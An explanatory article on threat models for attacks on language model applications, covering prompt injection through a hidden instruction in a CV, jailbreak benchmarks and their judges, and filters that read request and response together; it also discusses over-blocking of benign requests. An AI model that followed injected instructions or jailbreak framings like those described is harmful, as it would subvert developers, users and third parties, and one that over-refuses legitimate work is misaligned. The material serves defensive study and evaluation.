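# Threat models for attacks on language model applications that use the request and the response together

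## Language model applications and how threats to them are described

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A *language model application*, such as a chatbot, code assistant or email assistant, combines a model with instructions, data sources and sometimes tools. The *request* is what the user sends to the application, and the *response* is the text, code or action it returns. Developers commonly guard these applications with filters that inspect either the request or the response. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse that such filters miss because the signs of bad intent appear in one and the usable harm in the other. For example, a user may request a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or money) for staff training. The request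 looks legitimate, and training courses do need examples, but the resulting email may work just as well on real victims. Judging such a case requires looking at the request and response together. A *threat model* describes this kind of attack by specifying who attacks, what they can see and do, what they want, and what the defender can see and do.

### The path of one request

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that scores CVs for recruiters. Suppose a recruiter asks such a system to score one candidate's CV against a job's requirements and to book an interview if the score is high enough.

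When the recruiter types a sentence, the application's software puts it into a longer text, the *context*, which the model receives. The context usually opens with the system instructions (or system prompt), which the developer wrote in advance and the recruiter normally never sees. They cover what the tool is for, how to score, and what to keep confidential. The recruiter's sentence follows, then the CV, which the software has fetched from a folder of applications. The context may also include notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools, here a calendar and an email account. A filter may inspect the request at this point, before the model produces anything.

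The assembled text then goes to the company that runs the model. Its interface checks who is calling, enforces rate limits and content policies, and bills for use. A serving engine then processes the request alongside those of other customers. If the text the model returns calls for a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One request can therefore set off a chain of calls to look up free slots, choose one and write the invitation. A second filter may check the result before release. In this case, the response is a score on the recruiter's screen and an invitation in the candidate's inbox, so part of it reaches someone who never used the application.

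*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., November 2026), a review of security research on models sold as a cloud service, divides this machinery into layers by who runs them. The *provider* owns or licenses the model and operates the serving engine and the interface. The *developer* controls how the context is assembled: the system instructions, the data sources, the tools and the loop that connects them. The *user* controls the request and any files sent with it. A *third-party content source*, here the candidate, controls only a document that enters the context. The review also includes resellers and gateways that relay traffic between developers and providers, and the upstream suppliers of training data and model files. Who controls what depends on how the model is deployed. For instance, a bank that runs a model in its own environment takes over or audits part of what a cloud provider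 would otherwise do alone.

Providers rank these parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar list of Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its interface, and end users, and neither list includes the candidate who wrote the CV.

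### Instructions and data in one stream

No technical mechanism enforces that ranking. Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries, which are lines between parties who have no reason to trust one another. One runs through the context, separating the developer's instructions from the user's input, and the user's input from third-party content. It is the only one of the five with no enforcement point in current models. All three kinds of text reach the model as tokens (words or fragments of words) in a single sequence.

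Engineers removed a similar weakness from older systems. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could operate the switch by whistling into the handset. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have an equivalent fix. A developer can send the command and the values separately, and the database engine will then never interpret a value as a command.

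David C argues that no such remedy exists for language models, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. If a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may therefore act on it. Developers can mark the CV as quoted material, and providers can train models to give less weight to instructions from outsiders. Both measures make the attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever rule it out, and advises developers to limit what the system can do rather than rely on keeping bad text away from it. This is also why the filters around the model, and how much of the exchange each one receives, matter so much.

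### Four questions

A usable threat model answers four questions: who attacks, with what access, for what goal, and what the defender can observe.

The first two usually go together, since a person's position in the system determines what they can access. Zhou and colleagues distinguish six classes of attacker, and one person may belong to several.

| Attacker | Access | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
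| User who can only send requests | Text in and out, sometimes the model's token probabilities | Obtain prohibited content, override the developer's instructions, copy the model or its data, exhaust resources |
| User who customises the model | Uploads training examples through the provider's service | Remove refusals, implant behaviour |
| Content injector | Web pages, documents, emails or tool results that enter the context | Hijack the task, extract the context, corrupt answers, run up costs |
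| Side-channel observer | Timing on shared machines, or a view of encrypted traffic | Infer other customers' requests or responses |
| Provider or intermediary | Everything that passes through the service | Read customer data, substitute a cheaper model, misreport usage |
| Supply-chain attacker | Training data, model files, software that loads them | Plant a backdoor, take over the host |

Misuse that depends on the wording of requests, documents and responses mostly involves the query-only user and the content injector, neither of whom needs much skill. Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) note in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* that such attackers need no knowledge of the model's design and no access to the machines it runs on, which makes these attacks much easier to attempt than traditional attacks on machine learning systems.

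To describe the attacker's goal, Derner and colleagues sort attacks by target, which can be the user, the model, or a third party whom the attacker uses the model's output to harm. A threat model also has to state the goal precisely enough to decide whether an attempt succeeded. This requirement causes problems when researchers count successful attacks.

The defender's position varies as much as the attacker's. A provider can retrain the model, but a developer who rents it through an interface can only add checks around it. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers could deploy 20 themselves, and the other 30 required action by the provider. Some developers' checks receive only the request, some only the response, some both, and some the whole conversation.

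In the hiring tool example, changing only the attacker changes which defence the developer needs. Suppose the goal is to get an unqualified candidate an interview. If the candidate is the attacker and has hidden an instruction in the CV, the recruiter's request is innocent, so filtering requests would not help and the developer needs to scan incoming documents. If the attacker is instead the recruiter, a friend of the candidate who tells the tool to disregard the scoring rules, the CV is clean and the manipulation is in the request, where a different filter might catch it. In both cases the response is a high score and a booked interview. A strong, honest candidate would get the same response, so a defender who receives only the response cannot tell the three cases apart.

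Research fields also differ in whom they assume to be malicious. Zhou and colleagues found that work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while work on prompt injection assumes a malicious third party and a benign user. Research on model stealing assumes that customers attack the provider, and research on encrypted computation assumes that the provider may try to read private data. The dishonest recruiter fits the first two fields only loosely, as a malicious user who wants the developer's scoring rules rather than forbidden content. Researchers rarely state their assumptions using a common description of the system, so a developer who adopts a defence from each field cannot easily tell which risks remain. Of the 120 studies in the review, 65 involve the query-only user, and only seven span more than one layer of the system. Zhou and colleagues deliberately only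 sampled the very large literature on jailbreaks and injection, so the field's tilt toward the query-only user may well be stronger than in these counts.

### Five categories and one loose name

Thota and colleagues apply their threat model to five categories of misuse. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model produces content it was trained to refuse. In *prompt injection*, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user; the injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email or document. *Phishing* covers deceptive emails, fake login pages and scam messages that a model can write for use against others. *Cyber misuse* covers malware and practical help with breaking into systems or stealing credentials. *Harmful content* covers hate, harassment, sexually explicit material without an educational or similar purpose, and instructions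 for dangerous acts.

These categories overlap. Jailbreaks and injections are methods of getting output from an application, whereas phishing, cyber misuse and harmful content are kinds of output a person might get, so a single exchange can easily involve both. In their test data, Thota and colleagues use the HarmBench benchmark for harmful content and its cybercrime part for cyber misuse, and one of their jailbreak collections includes requests about malware and fraud. Phishing often needs no jailbreak, because a plausible framing of the request is enough.

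In the survey *SoK*, Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the looser term "prompt hacking" for three attacks that manipulate the text a model receives: jailbreaking, injection, and *prompt leaking*, which extracts the application's hidden system instructions. They complain that writers often use "jailbreak" and "injection" interchangeably although the aims differ. The complaint is fair because the attacks harm different parties. A jailbreak breaks the provider's usage policy, an injection subverts the instructions of the developer or the user, and a leak exposes text that the developer may regard as a trade secret. Reporting only that an application "resists prompt hacking" therefore leaves out who the attacker was and what they wanted.

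### Counting failures

Researchers score a defence by running it on cases that they have already labelled unsafe or legitimate. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 of each, with these invented results:

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *attack success rate* is the share of unsafe cases that pass the defence: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate cases that the defence blocks: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that the defence catches, here 90%, so on the same set of cases recall and attack success rate add up to 100%. *Precision* is the share of blocked cases that really were unsafe, 900 out of 950, or 94.7%. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall into a single figure:

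F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 ÷ (0.947 + 0.90) ≈ 0.92

The F1 score gives more weight to the lower of precision and recall, but it can still make a bad filter look better than it is. A filter that blocked all 2,000 cases would make the application unusable, yet it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67. Researchers therefore report the false positive rate separately and measure it on *benign-sensitive requests*, which are legitimate requests on risky subjects such as malware analysis, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes.

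Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of unsafe cases. Thota and colleagues draw samples with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which is sensible for a test but unlike ordinary traffic. If one request in a thousand were unsafe, the filter in the table would receive 100 unsafe requests in every 100,000 and block 90 of them, along with 4,995 legitimate ones. Its precision would fall below 2%. In practice, the false positive rate would probably fall too, since most ordinary requests don't come close to a sensitive subject. The attack success rate and false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of unsafe cases, so they are safer to carry over from a test to a deployment, provided the safe and unsafe cases are each similar in kind to those in the test.

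*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has no definite meaning until a threat model specifies the criteria for success, the range of harmful goals under test, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Rates based on different threat models are no more comparable than the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment and the three-year rate for another. Criteria can also be exact but worthless, as in the paper's example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Even with sensible criteria, the person or program that applies them in a test follows the researchers' intended standard imperfectly, and the resulting errors affect the measured rate.

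An attack's success rate also depends on how researchers combine repeated attempts. An attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% if each attacker gets one try, and 65% if each gets ten independent tries and any success counts.

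## The single-turn jailbreak threat model

Researchers commonly test jailbreak resistance under a simple threat model. The attacker is a user who sends one request, reads the response, and succeeds if it breaks the provider's content policy. The user cannot inspect the system instructions, the filters or the model's *weights* (the numbers set during training), and cannot send a second message to build on the first answer. The defender is everything behind the interface, which may be a model alone, trained to refuse, or a model with filters around it. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, counts these attacks among the most practical and persistent threats to deployed models.

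### Scoring an answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this attacker a *security adversary* and define the goal formally. Write q for the request and a for the answer. Every request has a set T(q) of forbidden answers, and the attacker's score is

s(q, a) = 1 if a belongs to T(q), and 0 otherwise.

A model is secure only if no request produces a score of 1. Nobody can check every possible request, so researchers send a sample and average the scores to get the attack success rate.

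Because T depends on q, the score under this definition already depends on the request as well as the answer. The answer "Yes, at number 14" is harmless if the user asked whether a street has a bakery, but a privacy violation if the user asked whether a named woman lives there. However, only the wording of the request counts, so two people who send the same request and get the same answer receive the same score, whatever they plan to do next.

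Glukhov and colleagues also assume that attacker and defender both know T(q), since either can check whether an answer belongs to it. This holds for the crudest tests, such as whether the answer opens with a particular phrase of agreement, but much less so when the test is whether an answer would really help someone commit a crime. Most of the practical problems with this threat model come from the difficulty of checking the second kind of test.

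### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) is the current standard example. It tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Three have at most 31 billion parameters, and the other five are larger. It excluded closed models, partly because their providers' terms may prohibit adversarial testing and partly because the researchers wanted to control who keeps copies of the test requests.

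The test starts from 264 *seed* requests, each stating a harmful goal plainly. There are 24 for each of eleven *hazards*, categories of harm such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. To find them, the researchers ran about 12,000 existing test requests through twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, they favoured requests that most systems handled safely, so that an attack would have some resistance to overcome. Two reviewers then chose the final set.

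Each system received every seed as written and also in versions reworded with a jailbreak technique. No exchange included earlier conversation. Maple and colleagues use *attack* for the technique and *hazard* for the harm it might lead to. They separate the two because an attack can lead to many hazards, and different attacks can lead to the same hazard. This lets them report which harms a system guards against poorly and, separately, which techniques work. They implemented twelve attacks from existing work but reported results for eleven because of a limitation in their automated judge.

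The benchmark also needed a definition of a successful attack. In some studies, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful goal. A long, cooperative but useless reply passes the loosest test and fails the strictest, which is one reason Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates. Their own standard rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* measures how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much it helps someone carry the act out. A 2 on either scale makes a response unsafe for nine hazards, but only enablement counts for privacy and sexual content. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe.

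The judge rates the response and uses the request only as context, for instance to work out what a pronoun refers to. If an attack has disguised the request, the judge gets the plain seed request instead. A filter in a live product receives only the disguised version, so harm is harder to recognise in deployment than in the benchmark.

### The resilience gap

Across all systems, hazards and reported attacks, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, against 18.65% of responses to attacks. The *resilience gap* is the fall in the rate of safe responses:

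resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack
= (100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65)
= 88.92 − 81.35
= 7.57 percentage points

At these rates, 1,000 plain requests would produce about 111 unsafe responses, and 1,000 attacks about 187. The attack success rate of 18.65% alone would overstate the jailbreaks' effect, since the systems often gave unsafe responses without one. The paired baseline also separates two weaknesses, because systems that are equally safe on plain requests may differ in how easily a user can bypass their safeguards. MLCommons introduced the measure in an earlier version of the benchmark, in which none of 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating.

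The average conceals large differences between hazards. These are five of the eleven:

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

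Under attack, the systems' safety fell most for the hazards where they had refused most reliably. Maple and colleagues explain that these hazards had more refusals for an attack to get past. Violent crime was the best-guarded subject against plain requests but about as exposed as the rest under attack, so a developer who looked only at plain requests would overestimate how well it was protected.

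Some of these figures are based on very few responses. With 24 seeds and eight systems, each hazard has 192 plain exchanges, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses. A fourth would have raised that rate by a third but hardly changed the 15-point gap, so the gap is a more reliable finding than the roughly tenfold increase.

The result also depends on the choice of attacks. The two most effective categories produced unsafe responses 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the plain rate. A test with more of the strong attacks would have reported a larger gap for the same systems. The drop in the gap from 19.8 points in the earlier version to 7.57 is not evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. Comparisons are valid within one version, which tests every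 system with the same seeds and judge.

### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. A fourth, GPT-OSS 120B, had a gap of 3.3 points, while the three small systems averaged about 21. If all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero, so the overall figure of 7.57 is not typical of either group.

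Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot yet choose between them. The system may misinterpret the reworded request and give a harmless answer. The judge may fail to detect harm in an oddly formatted response. Or the system may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever the request is about.

Refusing requests based on resemblance would be a real defence, but it might also block harmless requests that look similar. The benchmark cannot measure these mistaken refusals because all its seeds are harmful. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that accounts for them by combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests of the same type.

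### Errors of the automated judges

People cannot read every response in a test of this size, so a group of language models applies the two scales. Maple and colleagues compared the group's verdicts with human labels on 859 responses. The group passed 16.4% of the responses people labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. The researchers had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to increase false alarms. The human labels are imperfect too. Nine reviewers labelled an initial 40 responses and mostly agreed on the final verdict, but only one reviewer labelled each of the others.

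These error rates can't be used to correct the 18.65%. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses in the main test, the reported unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe systems. The judge must have had a much lower false alarm rate there than on the labelled set, but how much lower is unknown.

What this does to the resilience gap depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the judge misses a share m of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, both with and without an attack. Then

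measured gap = (1 − m − f) × true gap,

and the errors make the gap look smaller than it is. If attacks produce strange-looking responses that the judge wrongly flags more often, the errors can instead create a gap where none exists. Maple and colleagues accept that error rates may vary between attacks, hazards and systems. They advise against reading the unsafe-response rates as precise, and put more trust in grades that compare each system with a fixed reference system.

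Other studies have found the same weakness. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a purpose-built classifier and three general chat models with human verdicts on 596 responses. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged about 117 responses for every 100 that people called harmful. The chat models had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65, and the one with the lowest recall flagged about seven responses for every 100. Two research groups using different judges could therefore report attack success rates for the same responses that differ more than tenfold.

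*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges, audited against 6,642 human labels, were on average only slightly more accurate than chance under attack. The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This leaves out plain refusals, which any judge would get right, so accuracy over a whole test should be higher. The audit's more worrying finding concerns attacks that try thousands of variations of a request and keep the response a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of 100 independent harmless responses as a success. Part of an attack's reported strength may come from such mistakes.

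### Why the attacks stay private

Maple and colleagues withhold the reworded requests, the code that produced them and the details of the judge for two reasons. A published attack could save attackers work, especially against open-weight models, which no one can patch centrally. Developers could also train their models on known test requests, or tune them to a known judge, and so raise their scores without making the models safer. Because nobody can recall a published result, the researchers weighed the worst realistic harm that each disclosure might cause.

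The earlier *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) committed to publishing jailbreak prompts so that others could reproduce the results. Under the MLCommons policy, only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full record, and everyone else has to take the figures largely on trust. This is a real loss for a method whose main attraction is repeatability, but it is probably justified when the test covers weapons and child sexual exploitation. The MLCommons researchers also withheld each system's results by hazard because they could not yet calculate proper margins of error.

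### Cost and severity

The eight open-weight systems are a poor guide to the leading closed models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt would break the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Those tests include attacks over several messages, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the MLCommons figures.

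A patient attacker may still succeed against a model with a low attack success rate, so some testers measure the effort required. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, two of four leading models could each be jailbroken for under $300. For the other two, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An attack success rate based on one try per request would not show this difference in cost.

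A trivial lapse and a disastrous one also both score 1. A draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack requires, and how easily others could discover the technique. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe at the time, when no other tool could find the flaw. It would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model's output would be the same. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a similar rating system.

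### Harm that the score misses

This threat model would miss some harm even with better judges and finer scales, because an attacker can get what they want from exchanges that each score 0. Glukhov and colleagues point out that people can assemble illegal instructions or a deepfake from outputs that are each acceptable. They call an attacker who learns forbidden information this way an *inferential adversary*.

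Context is missing too. Anthropic observes that much of the daily work of security professionals, such as breaking into a system to test it, is technically the same as a crime. The difference is who does the work and with whose authorisation. T(q) can reflect those facts only if the request mentions them, and a criminal can claim to have permission.

Finally, an attack is scored as soon as the response arrives. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) deliberately excluded attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people, such as phishing, from the scope of the MLCommons tests. The exclusion keeps later events out of the measurements, since a phishing email's success depends on the person who opens it after the exchange has ended.

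## The threat model built on request and response together

The threat model that Thota and colleagues published in June 2026 covers two mistakes made by filters that read only the request or only the response. Such a filter can miss a phishing email requested for staff training, because the request and the response may each look acceptable alone. Thota and colleagues call this an *intent–harm mismatch*. The filter can also wrongly flag a response full of alarming text when the user had received a scam and wanted it explained.

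### The attacker and the defender

The attacker is a user who can only write to the application in ordinary language. As in the single-turn jailbreak threat model, they cannot inspect the model, its instructions or its safety checks. They also cannot tamper with the model before it is deployed. They may ask outright, claim a professional purpose, invent a fictional setting, or spread a goal over several messages. They succeed when the application's response breaks the defender's safety policy.

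The defender runs a separate check outside the model. The check uses the request and the *candidate response*, the model's finished text before it is delivered, to determine whether to deliver that response. Like a developer who rents a model, the defender cannot retrain the model or inspect its internals, so the same check can work with any model.

Thota and colleagues give the defender two goals, which are to block unsafe exchanges and to allow benign-sensitive requests such as phishing-awareness training or malware analysis. The second goal gives the defender a strong reason to read the request, which often shows why an alarming response is legitimate.

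Checking a response before delivery makes the user wait for both the full response and the result of the check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier at Anthropic that instead reads the request first and then keeps checking the response while the model writes it. This can stop a harmful answer partway, but the classifier must judge from an unfinished text whether the whole exchange will be harmful. Timing matters even more when the response is an action, because a check that waits for the final message may run after the application has already sent an email or changed a file.

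### Three exchanges that defeat one-sided rules

Thota and colleagues state their threat model in prose, without mathematics. The notation here is not theirs, but it makes the central claim easier to test. Let x be the request and y the response, and let

L(x, y) = 1 if the pair is unsafe, and 0 if it is safe.

A one-sided defence is a rule f(x) on the request x or a rule g(y) on the response y, which returns 1 to block and 0 to deliver. A defence that uses both texts is a rule h(x, y). The correct label L depends on both x and y, but f and g each use only one of them.

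Consider three exchanges:

- **A.** An employee asks for phishing material for a staff-training course. The response lists warning signs. This is safe.
- **B.** The employee sends the same request. The response is a complete scam email, ready to send. This is unsafe.
- **C.** A user pastes in a scam email they have received and asks for an analysis. The response repeats the email with notes on how it works. This is safe.

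A request-only rule must treat A and B alike because x is identical in both, so it gets one of them wrong. If it allows the request, the scam in B gets through, and if it blocks the request, the employee in A loses a harmless list of warning signs.

A response-only rule has difficulty telling B from C because both responses contain a complete scam. Blocking every such text would wrongly block C, but allowing them all would let B through. A more sophisticated rule could detect the notes in C. But suppose the user in C had asked only for a clean copy of a badly scanned email, and the response matched the one in B word for word. Then g(y) would be the same for both, and no response-only rule could get both right.

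Better technology cannot remove this kind of error. If a share p of the responses to some request are unsafe, then for any request-only rule

error rate on that request ≥ min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose the training request produced a usable scam 30% of the time. Allowing it would be wrong in 30% of cases and blocking it in 70%, so even a perfect judge that saw only the request would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

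### A fourth exchange

A developer could handle A, B and C correctly with two separate filters, one that flags any request for phishing material and one that flags any response containing a complete scam, by blocking an exchange only when both filters flag it. The three exchanges therefore do not yet show that anyone needs to judge request and response as a unit.

That rule fails when the response is harmful only in light of the request. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user says they want to build a bomb of a certain size and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosives. The answer is the school formula for the volume of a sphere, which no response filter would flag. OpenAI wants the model to refuse, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. If a user asks for the same volume without suggesting that they intend to build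 anything, the model should answer. We call the first exchange D.

| Exchange | Correct decision | Request filter | Response filter | Block if both flag | Block if either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: training request, warning signs | Deliver | Flags | Passes | Deliver | Block (wrong) |
| B: training request, usable scam | Block | Flags | Flags | Block | Block |
| C: analysis of a received scam | Deliver | Passes | Flags | Deliver | Block (wrong) |
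| D: stated plan, innocent formula | Block | Flags | Passes | Deliver (wrong) | Block |

The filters give the same pair of results for exchanges A and D, but the correct decisions differ, so no rule based only on those two yes-or-no results can get all four exchanges right.

A finer request filter could handle D correctly by distinguishing a stated plan to hurt people from a merely sensitive subject. It would not help when the response can't be understood without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found such responses when they tested Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate classifiers for requests and responses. Some outputs looked benign to the response classifier because their meaning was clear only alongside the request. These outputs are the clearest case for a rule h(x, y) that evaluates both texts together.

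The four exchanges also expose a weakness in Thota and colleagues' description of the problem, which says that bad intent often resides in the request. This fits D, but the request in B is word for word the harmless request in A. All the evidence for blocking B is in the response, while the request in C gives the reason not to block it. So for phishing, much of the benefit of reading the request may come from avoiding false alarms rather than catching attackers.

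The idea of reading both texts predates this threat model. *Legilimens* (2024), a paper on content moderation for language model services, distinguishes moderation of the input, of the output, and of both, and allows a moderator to read the whole exchange even when it judges only one side. A filter can therefore read both texts and still return separate verdicts on them, which leaves the developer with the problem of A and D. Thota and colleagues' claim that existing defences typically examine only one side is too broad, because their own comparison lists several systems, including LlamaGuard and WildGuard, that inspect both. Their narrower claim, that these systems do not explicitly check how the intent and the harm relate, is more defensible.

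### How often the two sides disagree

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) measured one half of the mismatch at Microsoft. Annotators wrote 1,250 requests and sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters turned off. They then labelled each request and each response independently for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

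Most responses were less severe than the requests, and only 40 were more severe. Of those 40, 32 followed requests that the annotators had rated completely safe. A defender who used the request label to decide which responses to review would have found 109 of the 141 harmful responses, missed those 32, and reviewed about 740 harmless ones. These figures use human labels, so the errors come from relying on the request alone, not from a poor filter.

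Most of the missed responses were mild, with 29 at the lowest harmful rating and none at the highest. All seven of the most severe responses followed requests that were also labeled harmful to some degree. For these four subjects, a request filter therefore misses mostly mild harm, and its bigger problem is overblocking. The study did not cover phishing or malware, where a plausible purpose is easier to invent and the mismatch between request and response may well be worse. The annotators also wrote requests to cover every severity level, so the rates do not describe ordinary traffic.

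Judging responses was even harder for automated graders. GPT-5 had a precision of 0.82 when it graded requests and 0.23 when it graded responses. Part of this drop occurs only because harmful responses are rare. But 233 of the 329 errors on responses were false alarms, and educational or explanatory framing accounted for nearly half of all the errors. Cases like Exchange C, in which alarming text appears inside an explanation, are therefore common.

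### Five types of task

Thota and colleagues also want the defender to identify which of five types of task the user has set, because existing filters tend to confuse creating content with processing it. *Generative* tasks ask for something new, such as an email or a program. *Regenerative* tasks ask the model to translate, summarise or analyse existing content without adding harmful information. *Instructional* tasks ask for step-by-step guidance. *Contextual* tasks place the goal in an educational, research or creative setting. *Multi-turn* tasks spread the goal over several messages, so that only the sequence reveals it. For multi-turn tasks, the defender joins the conversation so far into one context and judges that, but the check keeps no memory between sessions.

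Distinguishing generative from regenerative tasks separates B from C and should reduce false alarms. Regenerative tasks can still be harmful, since a translated weapons manual is dangerous to readers who could not use the original. Thota and colleagues therefore have the defender assess the content separately from the task type.

The five types overlap because they describe different features of an exchange. "Generative" and "regenerative" describe where the content comes from, "instructional" the form of the answer, "contextual" the setting, and "multi-turn" the number of messages. One request can easily be generative, instructional and contextual at once. In the paper's worked example, a user asks where a film character would hide a body, and the response suggests a lake or river. The component that assesses the task labels this generative and treats the fictional setting as a separate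 observation, although the definitions would make it contextual too.

The instruction printed for that component defines only generative and regenerative tasks and describes them as very easy to tell apart, although Thota and colleagues write elsewhere that it defines each task type. A reader cannot tell how much the five-way scheme contributed to their results.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) records the intent, the area of harm and the kind of help separately, and divides help into explanation, recommendation, planning, troubleshooting, optimisation and transformation. This handles some cases better than Thota and colleagues' scheme. Their printed definition of regenerative help includes paraphrasing and grammar correction, so it covers polishing a clumsy scam email, even though the result is more dangerous than the original. Under *OpenSafeIntent*, the polishing could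 count as optimisation, while plain translation would be transformation.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that models' safety depends on the kind of help requested. They gave 20 models benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks and counted a model as consistently safe on a task only if all three responses were safe. Models did best on planning and procedure, where the danger is obvious, and markedly worse on explanation and troubleshooting. A defender who looked mainly for step-by-step instructions would miss some of the responses that most need checking, because an explanation of why something fails can help an attacker even if it contains no steps.

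### Comparison with the single-turn jailbreak model

| | Single-turn jailbreak | Request and response together |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | User who sends one crafted request | User who writes one or more requests in ordinary language |
| Unit judged | The response, against a harmful goal that the tester already knows | The request and response as a pair, sometimes with earlier messages |
| Success test | The response fulfils the harmful goal or breaks the content policy | The defence delivers an unsafe pair |
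| Need to defeat a refusal | Yes | No; a plausible purpose may be enough |
| Defender's view | Varies, from a model alone to a model with filters | The request and the finished response, but nothing inside the model |
| Typical error | The judge miscounts useless or oddly formatted replies | The defence misreads the purpose, and so blocks honest work or accepts a pretext |

The two models' success tests are more similar than they appear in the table. Glukhov and colleagues' set of forbidden answers, T(q), already varies with the request. If T(x) were defined as every response y for which L(x, y) = 1, the two models would count exactly the same exchanges as successful attacks.

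Jailbreak tests and live products differ more in what the judge knows. A judge in a jailbreak test usually receives a plain statement of the harmful goal, as the general-purpose judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* did. A defender in a live product must estimate L from the request and response, and the request may misrepresent the user's purpose.

If a model answers the training request with a usable scam, a test that looks for broken refusals may never include the exchange, because there was no refusal to break. Under the broader threat model, the exchange is a successful attack.

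### Intent is an inference

The request and response often do not settle whether an exchange is safe, but using the notation L(x, y) means assuming they do. A trainer and a thief can send the same request and receive the same response. Let z stand for everything outside the exchange that affects whether it is safe, such as who the user is and what they will do next. If the correct label depends on z, then h(x, y), like f(x), must give one verdict to cases that need different ones. Its error rate on that pair is again at least min(p, 1 − p), where p is now the share of cases in which the missing facts make the pair unsafe.

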